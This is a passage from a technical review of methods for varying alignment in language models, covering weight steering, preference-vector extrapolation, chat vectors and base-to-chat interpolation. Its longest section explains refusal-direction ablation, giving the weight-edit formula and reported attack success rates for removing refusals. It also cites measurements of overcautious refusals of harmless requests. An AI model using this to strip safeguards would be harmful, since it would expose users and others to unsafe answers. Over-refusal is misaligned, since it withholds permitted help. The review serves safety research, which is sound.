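The subtraction removes whatever the two fine-tunes have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on the sycophantic answers moves two weights by 0.05 and 0.02, and training on the frank answers moves them by 0.05 and −0.02. The difference is 0 and 0.04. The first weight's change cancels because it came from something both sets share, perhaps the style of the questions or the length of the answers. A vector from a single fine-tune would have kept it. Differences that correlate with the trait remain, including unwanted ones. If the sycophantic answers are also more cheerful, w contains some cheerfulness.

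#### What it changed

The developers mostly compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone. On sycophancy tests that were further from the training questions than those in earlier work, activation steering was surprisingly weak, and weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. The results were similar on a toy arithmetic dataset where the user's suggested answer was always right during training and always wrong in the test, so the model learned to agree and then had to stop.

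For refusals they set a harder problem. They trained a model never to refuse questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wanted it to keep refusing harmful requests. They took their refusal examples only from a narrow set of extremely harmful questions. They then tested the model on harmful questions worded like school mathematics problems, where the training to always answer mathematics questions conflicts with refusing harmful ones. Adding a refusal vector to the weights worked on this test, but activation steering with the same examples didn't. However, simply mixing the refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalized surprisingly well, so the test shows that weight steering works but not that it is necessary.

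They also built vectors for "evil" behaviour and used them to detect induced misalignment. They compared the evil vector with the weight changes in models fine-tuned on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and in models fine-tuned on control datasets. With a few exceptions, the first group's weight changes had a higher cosine similarity to the evil vector, so those models could be identified without finding a question on which they misbehaved.

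This makes the method attractive for a susceptibility experiment, because it changes the kind of alignment that emergent misalignment damages, which mostly doesn't include refusals. It also has some of the same circularity as the unsafe twin. If bad fine-tuning moves the weights partly along the evil vector, then a model that already has some of that vector added starts partway there. An experimenter would want to report the cosine similarity between the alignment vector and the weight change from the later fine-tuning, and be suspicious of any result where it is large.

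#### Side effects

The evidence on side effects is limited. The developers checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which can miss a model becoming repetitive or worse at long answers, and they say the method needs broader capability testing. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing between an ethical and an unethical option, results depended surprisingly heavily on the exact format, though weight steering led to fewer contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer than activation steering did.

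The vector may also miss subtler misalignment, because a model wrote its training answers to show what an evil or sycophantic assistant would say, and people can recognise them as such. If it does, adding or subtracting the vector would change only the obvious kind.

### Going past the aligned model

So far k has mostly been negative, which takes alignment away. A positive k moves an already aligned model further in the direction that training moved it, and the evidence on the effects looks contradictory.

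Zheng and colleagues found that it helps. Their method, ExPO, takes an instruction-tuned model θ₀ and its preference-trained version θ₁, and continues past θ₁ by a multiple α of the difference:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here α is the same as k. The argument for it rests on the vector being short. Let ω(θ) be a score for how well a model's answers match human preferences. Over a small enough distance, any smooth score changes roughly in a straight line, so

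ω(θ₀ + γΔθ) ≈ ω(θ₀) + γ ∇ω(θ₀) · Δθ

where Δθ is the vector, γ is the fraction of it, and ∇ω is the slope of the score. Preference training raised the score between γ = 0 and γ = 1, so the slope along the vector is positive. If the line stays straight a little beyond γ = 1, the score keeps rising. As a check, they tried values of γ between 0 and 1 on several models and found that the scores lay in between as well.

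To test this, they stopped Zephyr's preference training early at several points and extrapolated from each. A separate reward model, which scores answers, picked the best α using 1,000 instructions. The final test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. The win rates below include a correction for the judge's liking for long answers:

| Share of preference training done | Best α | Win rate before | Win rate after |
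|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, a model with a fifth of the training beat the fully trained one. Extrapolation also raised the win rates of twelve finished models, ranging from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, by 0.3 to 4.5 points, with α no higher than 0.5.

The best α falls steeply as training goes on, probably because longer training makes a longer vector. If the vector's length grew in proportion to the number of steps, the best end points would lie at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 times the length of the full preference step. The useful distance would then stay within about a factor of two while α varies by a factor of 27. This is only a guess, because nobody has measured the lengths of the early vectors.

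A given k therefore has no fixed meaning. Even the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, greatly affects the best scale. With the same data and number of steps, the best α was 2.5 for AdamW (the usual choice), 15.0 for AdaGrad and 0.4 for RMSprop. Comparing two models at k = 1 is not very informative unless their vectors came from the same recipe. It would be better to report the distance moved and the measured change in behaviour.

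#### When it breaks

When α was too large, the scores dropped sharply and the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop. Zheng and colleagues also tried extrapolating from the base model past the instruction-tuned one, but this usually didn't help. Some of the resulting models had trouble producing the marker that ends an answer, or produced special markers in the wrong places.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, had the same problem with the full vector from base to chat. They used Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose released chat versions include all of post-training. They report that λ above 1 "catastrophically" degraded performance, and they kept λ between 0 and 1 for the rest of their work.

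The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that a model may tolerate a short step past the aligned weights but break under a long one. For the fully trained Zephyr, ExPO's best step was 0.3 × 0.0357, or about 0.011. With the full base-to-chat vector, λ = 1.1 means a step of about 0.099, nine times as long, and λ = 2 means a step about 92 times as long. ExPO's step would correspond to λ = 1.011 on that vector, a value few people would think to test.

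The content of the vector probably matters too. Preference training improves answers by degrees, and a model can usually be a bit more helpful or thorough than it is. Instruction tuning teaches a chat format, including where to put the markers and when to stop. Once a model follows that format correctly, moving further along the vector can only break it. This would fit the failures that Zheng and colleagues saw. They offer a similar explanation, that instruction tuning teaches new things while preference training mostly adjusts what the model already does.

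The effects of length and content are hard to separate here because only the longer vector contains the chat format. A fair test would extend both vectors from the same chat model by the same distance. If the base-to-chat vector did harm even at a step of 0.011, length couldn't be the whole explanation.

Too much preference training can also spoil the short vector. Storm-7B, which had three rounds of preference training, collapsed at α = 0.1, possibly because it had overfitted to the reward model that guided it. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own model first on the pairs with the largest differences in length, the gains from extrapolation nearly vanished, apparently because the vector pointed towards longer answers instead of better ones.

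The two teams also measured different things. Zheng and colleagues chose α to maximise a preference score and then tested with a judge of preferences, whereas Hu and colleagues tested accuracy and calibration. ExPO's results were less favourable on ordinary tests, where it mostly amplified the existing effects of preference training. In the partly trained models, it raised scores on TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions) and lowered them on GSM8K. Among the finished models, a Llama 3 model fell from 67.3% to 59.6% on GSM8K, while one of the Zephyr models doubled from 14.0% to 28.3%. Zheng and colleagues think that unsuitable prompt formats may explain part of this, but changes this large in either direction would spoil an experiment that depends on constant capability.

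Positive values of k are therefore much less useful than negative ones for the susceptibility experiment. They give a narrow usable range beyond the aligned model, and only when the vector is short. Refusal scores can't be used to find where that range ends, because a model may keep refusing harmful requests after it has lost the ability to follow harmless ones.

### Putting safety back after fine-tuning

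Adding an alignment vector to a third model, a chat model whose safety fine-tuning has eroded, might also restore that safety without more training.

Huang and colleagues tested something close to this with their Traditional Chinese model. They compared three versions, all with the same continued pretraining and the same Chinese fine-tuning. One started from the Llama 2 base model, one started from the chat model, and one started from the base model and received the chat vector at the end. GPT-3.5 judged the answers to 200 prompts in each category, and these are the shares of unsafe answers:

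| Category | From base | From chat | From base, vector added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| Crimes | 37.5% | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Ethics and morality | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Mental health | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Adding the vector last gave safer answers than starting from the chat model in most categories, which suggests that the Chinese training undid part of what the chat model had learned. The differences in the last two rows come to a few answers out of 200. Repairing a chat model after such training would use the same arithmetic, though the model that received the vector here had never been a chat model.

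The same addition also raised the model's instruction-following score from 6.13 to 7.37, so the vector's effect wasn't specific to safety. On the instruction-tuned Chinese-LLaMA, adding the full vector cut unsafe answers about insults from 5.0% to 2.0%, but the model answered more than half of the safety prompts in English.

A narrower vector might make the repair more specific. In the refusal test with school mathematics problems, contrastive weight steering used a vector made only from refusals and their opposite to add refusals to a model that had learned in training never to refuse. Such a vector could still change other behaviours, because a fine-tune can affect several at once.

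## Removing the refusal direction

Refusal ablation requires only the chat model's weights, a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, with no second model or fine-tuning.

### The refusal direction

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back. In a model with about 8 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Directions in that space often correspond to properties of the text, such as its language, topic or sentiment.

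Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction by running each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream just before the model began its answer and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the harmful instructions might average (2, 1) and the harmless ones (1.1, −0.2). The difference is (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. Dividing by that length gives the unit-length refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

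They did this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models originally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from the residual stream suppressed the refusals and produced unsafe answers, which the team checked by counting refusal phrases and using a separate safety classifier. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

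How well removal works can depend on the system prompt. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2-7B-chat had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. For Qwen 7B, the rate was 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect. Arditi and colleagues compute many candidate differences and keep the one that affects refusal most. They warn that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or nothing with a simple name.

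### Removal as a dial

The edit changes every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − s · r rᵀ W

Here rᵀW measures how much of each column of W lies along r, and r rᵀW is the part of W along r. The edit removes a fraction s of that part, where s is the ablation strength. Arditi and colleagues published the edit with s = 1, and smaller values give weaker versions of it.

Each column of W goes through the same calculation as a single vector x, which becomes x − s(r · x)r. Taking x = (2, 1), the product r · x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so full removal subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6):

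| s | Edited vector | Amount along r | Amount at right angles to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

Everything at right angles to r stays as it was.

An experimenter can also subtract the direction from the residual stream while the model runs, instead of editing the weights. The two methods give identical results at s = 1 but not at smaller values. Editing the weights shrinks each layer's contribution once, so at s = 0.1 roughly 90% of the refusal component remains. Subtracting a tenth of the component after every layer shrinks the early contributions repeatedly, so after 30 layers only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the first one is left. Neither figure is exact, because later layers also respond to the changed input. Even so, the same s = 0.1 can remove a small part of the refusal component in one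 experiment and nearly all of it in another.

Few published measurements use ablation weights between 0 and 1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether models can report on their own internal states, used weights from 0.01 to 0.3 on five models, but its test had ten prompts, too few to trace a curve. If the weights apply at every layer, a weight of 0.3 may also be close to full removal.

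Experiments with related directions suggest that refusal can change by degrees. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computed a direction from the average difference in activity between a model trained to resist jailbreaks and the original. Adding more of this direction to the original model made it refuse progressively more jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model gradually undid the defence. At the strongest setting, the model also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. But this isn't the standard refusal direction, and adding a fixed amount of a direction is different from removing a fraction of the activity along it.

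The threshold that may explain the flat stretch between Llama 2 and its chat version could also apply to s, so here too it is safer to pick models by their measured refusal rate. Combining the next-token scores of the original and ablated models is another way to get behavior between the two.

### One component instead of every weight

Ablation at s = 0.5 halves one component of each matrix and leaves the rest of post-training in place, whereas interpolation at λ = 0.5 undoes half of every weight change from post-training. Ablation subtracts a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector r. The full edit removes one of the 4,096 dimensions in which a layer can write.

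Ablation is an attractive second way to vary alignment, alongside interpolation, because it targets one behaviour, refusal. It also avoids much of the circularity of the unsafe twin, because it uses harmful requests but no harmful answers, and does not train the model on those requests.

Some refusal is already present after pretraining, and the edit shrinks that part of the refusal component along with the part post-training added.

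### Base models refuse too

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted answers that opened with typical refusal phrases. The base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% on average, and the chat models refused 90%. So an ablated chat model that refuses nothing refuses far less often than its base model. To match the base model's refusal rate, an experimenter would have to use a value of s below 1.

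In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the base and chat models seem to share a refusal mechanism. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and removing that direction nearly eliminated its refusals. Post-training apparently strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already created.

LLaMA 1 is a partial exception. Its base model also refused about half the requests, and adding a refusal direction made it refuse more, but removing the direction didn't stop the refusals. The base model's answers were short and blunt, and with a direction taken from its own activations, it often claimed not to understand or not to be able to help. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the request, which could account for some of these results.

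Base models' refusals may come partly from ChatGPT's answers, which have spread across the web and into later training data. This can't be the only cause, because LLaMA 1 also refuses and its training data is older than ChatGPT. Developers of recent base models also filter out unsafe text or add instruction data during pretraining, so these models may already have had some alignment training.

A base model's refusal rate also depends on the prompt. The test labelled the speakers, usually as a user and an assistant, and a refusal is a plausible continuation when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in that format. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of its refusals were claims of incompetence. Matching an ablated model to a base model therefore only makes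 sense if both get the same prompt.

### Zero is not a neutral setting

Ablation assumes that a model won't refuse if its activations have no component along r. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) dispute this in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. Typical activations can be far from zero, and activations on harmless requests, which the model answers, usually have some component along r. In the invented example, the harmless average (1.1, −0.2) has a component of 0.5 along r, so full ablation moves every request to 0, below the level at which the model normally answers.

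They replace the component with a chosen level instead of removing it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r + (a + c · g) r

Here a is the component of the harmless average (0.5 in the example), g is the gap between the two averages (1.5), and c is the setting. Every request gets the harmless level at c = 0 and the harmful level at c = 1. This function is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

The difference was large in one of the ten models, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Directional ablation made it write strings of digits and symbols, while the affine edit at c = 0 gave readable answers. Counting refusal phrases would have scored the strings of digits and symbols as a successful attack.

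The two edits are quite different as dials, as the amounts along r show in the invented example:

| Edit | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ablation, s = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ablation, s = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine, c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Affine, c = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Affine, c = 1 | 2 | 2 |

Partial ablation shrinks the gap between harmful and harmless requests but doesn't remove it. Marshall and colleagues designed the affine edit to remove the gap at every setting, so that the setting alone determines whether the model refuses. With Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts had almost the same chance of a refusal at c = −0.5 and c = 1.5. But a model that refuses half of all requests regardless of content isn't half-aligned. Partial ablation is closer to what a susceptibility experiment needs, as long as the experimenter checks that the model still writes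 sensibly and distinguishes the two kinds of request.

### More than one direction

Several later papers find more than one direction that affects refusal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing the difference-of-means direction raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 1% to 65%, and removing five directions found by another method raised it to 96%. So setting s = 1 along one direction can leave a substantial share of refusals in place.

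The same paper removes random directions as a control, which any ablation experiment could copy. Removing up to ten of them did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, it raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the apparent effect of ablation in a small model may just be damage to the model.

Different directions may also correspond to different reasons for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates directions connected with safety and content policy from those connected with requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Adding more of a safety direction made refusals rise steeply and level off early, while adding more of a direction from the other group made them rise more gradually. At high strength, all the directions had nearly the same effect. These experiments added directions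 instead of removing them, but if removal works similarly, two teams using different directions could get similar results at s = 1 and different results at s = 0.5.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, separated refusals of harmful requests from false refusals, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a Python process. They computed a direction for each and found that the two overlap. These are the shares of requests that Llama-2-7B-chat answered after different edits:

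| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, minus its overlap with true refusal | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The last edit made the model much less overcautious and left its refusals of harmful requests almost intact. Experimenters can also subtract only part of the overlap, and varying that amount changes how the model treats ambiguous requests. The standard refusal direction affects refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, so increasing s also makes the model less overcautious, which most people wouldn't describe as making it less aligned.

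None of this proves that refusal needs several dimensions. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) learned to control refusal by rotating activations, without estimating a refusal direction, and its solutions ended up far from the usual direction. The paper does not conclude that refusal goes beyond one direction, because that would require testing how much control is lost when the rotation has to point towards the usual one. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ("abliteration" is a common name for refusal ablation), reviews the dispute and calls the evidence mixed. Young also points out that a model can have several refusal directions without it being necessary to remove them all.

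### Less aligned or only less guarded

An ablated model answers harmful requests, but its other dispositions may be unchanged. Arditi and colleagues report that the model's personality and its behaviour outside refusal didn't change in preliminary experiments.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) supports a similar view with a different edit, silencing 0.1% of the MLP activations in eight chat models. Refusals fell by more than half in six of them (from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B), and the answers stayed coherent. The paper describes refusal as a gate on top of an otherwise capable model. However, the average harmfulness score of the answers rose by only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models, so many of the requests the models stopped refusing did not get very harmful answers.

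Some ablated models also keep warning the user while they answer. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared a phrase count with a trained classifier on 900 answers from edited models. The phrase count classed 72.2% as non-refusals and the classifier classed 95.7%. The difference arose mostly because the models still used safety language such as "illegal" in answers that complied. This fits the "less guarded" reading, since the edited models still treat the request as dangerous. A phrase count can therefore overstate how much refusal remains, so an experimenter who uses one to set s may remove more than intended.

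Ablation can also change a model's behavior on tasks it never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and ablated models from two families on a decision task. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, yet the ablated models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing doubt. Their stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two families, even though both were ablated with the same method. If ablation only removed a restraint on what the models expressed, confidence should have moved in the same direction in both families.

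*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the refusal direction changes how a model talks about itself. The researchers inserted the activity pattern for a concept such as "bread" into Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The chat model said yes 10.8% of the time and the ablated model 63.8%. When there was no injection, the ablated model said yes 7.3% of the time and the chat model never did. The base model said yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. Ablation therefore doesn't turn a chat model back into a base model, since the ablated model keeps an ability that post-training created and the base model lacks. The result also suggests that the refusal direction affects what a model says about its inner states, perhaps because post-training teaches models to deny having any.

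"Less guarded" is the better description overall, though the edit can also shift a model's tone and judgement. The edit can show only a limited amount about susceptibility, because an ablated chat model has had all of its safety training and lacks only the refusals. If safety training makes a model fragile through some other change to its weights, the ablated model is just as fragile. A null result would therefore rule out only the refusals as a cause of fragility. The helpful-only GPT-4o is a better test of safety training.

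### What ablation costs in capability

Arditi and colleagues ran four standard tests on the original and edited models. ARC consists of school science questions. These are the changes in percentage points for the largest model in each family:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
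| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three columns are close to zero, and across all 13 models only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had changes outside the 99% confidence intervals. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark asks about stereotypes, conspiracy theories and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. The drop may be partly due to a change in alignment rather than capability.

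Multiple-choice tests may also be bad at detecting side effects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter, but it reduced the signs of refusal when the same model answered in its own words. If the direction has little influence on the choice of a letter, a steady MMLU score is weak evidence of how the edit affected longer answers.

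Ablation lowers scores more on tests that require long reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated the refusal direction in four open models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Refusals fell sharply, from 93.4% to 3.5% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Scores also fell in ten of twelve comparisons on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles), typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. These models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but most chat models are now reasoning models, so the older, milder results may be a poor guide to current models.

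The edited models also failed to finish their reasoning more often. With a direction taken from the end of the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish in 39.9% of cases, compared with 2.4% before the edit, and sometimes got stuck in a loop. With a direction taken from the reasoning, the figure was 4.1%. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which is more evidence that refusal in these models involves several directions. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave unfinished answers a harmfulness score of zero, so a model that often failed to finish would look safe.

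The choice of software can matter as much as the model. In the 2025 comparison, Young applied three abliteration tools to the same three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed by less than two points. Changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, both on Yi-1.5-9B with different tools. Each result is from a single run, but the standard error was about 1.3 points, so sampling noise doesn't explain the large loss.

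Even partly removing the refusal direction can reduce capability. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) measured capability as refusals fell. By the time the model answered 93% of the test questions, its scores had fallen by an average of 5.6% on general tasks and 14% on military ones. The losses were uneven, which an average over a few tests would hide. When 49% of refusals remained on the set used to tune the edit, the score on one military test had barely changed, while the score on another had dropped by 16.2%.

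Developers of these tools often use a quicker check, the divergence between the original and edited models' probabilities for the first word of an answer to a harmless prompt. In the 2026 comparison, Young capped this divergence at the same low value for every model and found that the cap didn't limit the loss of capability. A model can start its answers the same way and still reason worse later, so long answers need to be tested separately at each value of s. The edit also reduced unnecessary refusals of harmless requests in 41 of the 42 edited models.

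## Does capability stay fixed along the path?

Interpolation scales everything that post-training changed, so there is no particular reason to expect capability to stay fixed as λ changes. How much it changes depends on the ability measured. Hu and colleagues tested models with λ in steps of 0.1, and in their Gemma 3 models knowledge barely changed while mathematics and instruction following changed enormously.

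### What the tests measured

Hu and colleagues blended the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their main results use spherical interpolation. For most models they also tried the straight line and a third method, DARE-TIES, which discards some of the weight changes before mixing. Each model took five tests:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. The prompt included five solved examples.
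- GPQA, the graduate-level science test, with no examples.
- BBH, 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with three examples.
- The hardest problems in MATH, known as level 5, with four examples.
- IFEval, the test of precise instructions, with no examples.

They also measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The calculation sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

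calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right has an error of 0.30.

These are the results for Gemma-3-12B on the straight line, with accuracy in %:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH level 5 | IFEval | Calibration error (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
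| 0 (base) | 42.35 | 34.65 | 54.31 | 16.31 | 19.41 | 0.024 |
| 0.4 | 44.17 | 35.32 | 60.81 | 39.12 | 41.40 | 0.221 |
| 0.8 | 42.15 | 34.06 | 63.20 | 51.89 | 67.65 | 0.395 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.82 | 33.64 | 63.27 | 55.82 | 77.08 | 0.533 |

The models at λ = 0 and λ = 0.8 differ by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, but the λ = 0.8 blend solves more than three times as many hard mathematics problems, follows instructions more than three times as often, and is far more overconfident. An experimenter who checked only MMLU-Pro would wrongly conclude that the two models are equally capable.

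A model's confidence can change a lot while its accuracy stays fairly steady. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, Gemma-3-12B's average confidence on MMLU-Pro rises from about 45% to 66%, 82% and 93% down the four rows, while its accuracy stays within 4.4 points.

#### Scores that peak in the middle

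MMLU-Pro accuracy is highest at λ = 0.4, where it is 1.8 points above the base model's and 4.4 above the chat model's. The test has about 12,000 questions, so the sampling error on each score is under half a point and the peak is probably real. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, follows a similar pattern, rising from 56.2% to 58.8% at λ = 0.5 and then falling to 56.4%.

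Hu and colleagues describe such blends as "sweet spots" that beat both parents. Their explanation is that post-training pushes a model into a sharp minimum, where training error is low but rises quickly in nearby directions, and that blending moves the model back towards the flatter region around the base model. Other research associates flatter regions with better accuracy on new questions. They say they have no formal theory of why the blends beat both parents.

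Some of the reported gains are too small to trust. On GPQA, a Llama-3.1-8B blend scored 33.0%, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the chat model. Even the largest version of GPQA has only 546 distinct questions, so the 1.5-point gain over the base model is within the noise. Picking the best of nine blends also makes a lucky score more likely.

The best λ also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues suggest that λ = 0.5 generalises well across their benchmarks, but at that value Gemma-3-12B would score 12.5 points lower than the chat model on level 5 MATH.

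#### Size and smoothness

Hu and colleagues report that larger models give smoother curves. On MMLU-Pro, the scores of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models rise and fall gently, while those of the smallest models are more erratic, so the exact choice of λ matters more for them. Part of this difference may come from the plots, which stretch each model's scores to fill the same height. The 1-billion-parameter model scores 11.2% as a base model and 14.2% as a chat model, where guessing gives 10%, and stretching so narrow a range makes small random differences look large.

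They also say that the gain from blending grows with model size, which is true for the Gemma family but not consistently for Qwen2.5. In Gemma, the gain rises from less than a point at 4 billion parameters to more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, the best spherical blends beat the chat model by 1.3, 5.1 and 2.8 points at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

#### The last tenth of the path

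The Gemma-3-12B curves approach the chat model gradually. In other families, a large part of the change happens between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. These are accuracies with spherical interpolation:

| Model | Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | MATH level 5 | 16.3 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | IFEval | 19.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH level 5 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
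| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 29.4 | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH level 5 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 7.8 | 39.2 | 73.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B makes about half of its gain in instruction following in the last tenth of the path. Its calibration error on GPQA rises from 0.058 at the base model to 0.080 at λ = 0.9, and then to 0.320 at the chat model.

One explanation is that some post-training skills only work when the weights are very close to the chat model's. Another is that the blends and the released chat model ran under slightly different conditions, such as a different prompt template or end-of-answer marker. The Qwen2.5-7B results make the second explanation more plausible. As λ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, its IFEval score on the straight line is 43%, 27%, 50% and 33%, while spherical interpolation gives a steady climb from 41% to 53%. The two methods should produce nearly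 the same weights, and at λ = 0.6 their MMLU-Pro and MATH scores agree to within about half a point. The 20-point gap on IFEval alone therefore seems more likely to come from how the models ran than from a difference in capability.

An experimenter can check a jump in capability near the chat model by also testing λ = 0.95 and 0.99, and by running the chat model through the same merging software at λ = 1 instead of testing the released copy. If the jump remains, the chat model is a poor endpoint for a dose series, because its capability differs from its nearest neighbour's much more than capability differs between other adjacent models in the series.

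### Which abilities count as capability

The tests in the table measure at least four things:

- Knowledge, which MMLU-Pro and GPQA mostly test.
- The ability to use that knowledge when asked, for instance by writing out a full solution. MATH depends heavily on this.
- Following instructions, which IFEval tests directly.
- Calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

To decide which to hold fixed, it helps to go back to why capability was a suspect. Larger models seemed easier to corrupt, so the relevant abilities are those that larger models have more of. The Gemma results allow a comparison between the effect of size and the effect of post-training:

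| Test | Base 4B | Base 12B | Base 27B | Chat 4B | Chat 12B | Chat 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 27.9 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 47.8 |
| MATH level 5 | 7.3 | 16.3 | 24.9 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| IFEval | 20.9 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 80.6 |

MMLU-Pro scores depend strongly on model size and hardly at all on post-training. IFEval scores depend mainly on post-training, with all three base models at about 20% regardless of size. Calibration also depends mainly on post-training, with errors on MMLU-Pro below 0.05 for the three base models and between 0.48 and 0.64 for the chat models. It is therefore reasonable to treat instruction following and calibration as part of what λ varies, and knowledge as part of what has to stay fixed.

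Mathematics is the difficult case because it depends on both model size and chat training. Going from the 12-billion to the 27-billion-parameter base model adds 8.6 points on MATH, while going from base to chat at 12 billion parameters adds 39.5. So if mathematical ability makes a model easier to corrupt, interpolating from base to chat changes that cause more than the increase in size does.

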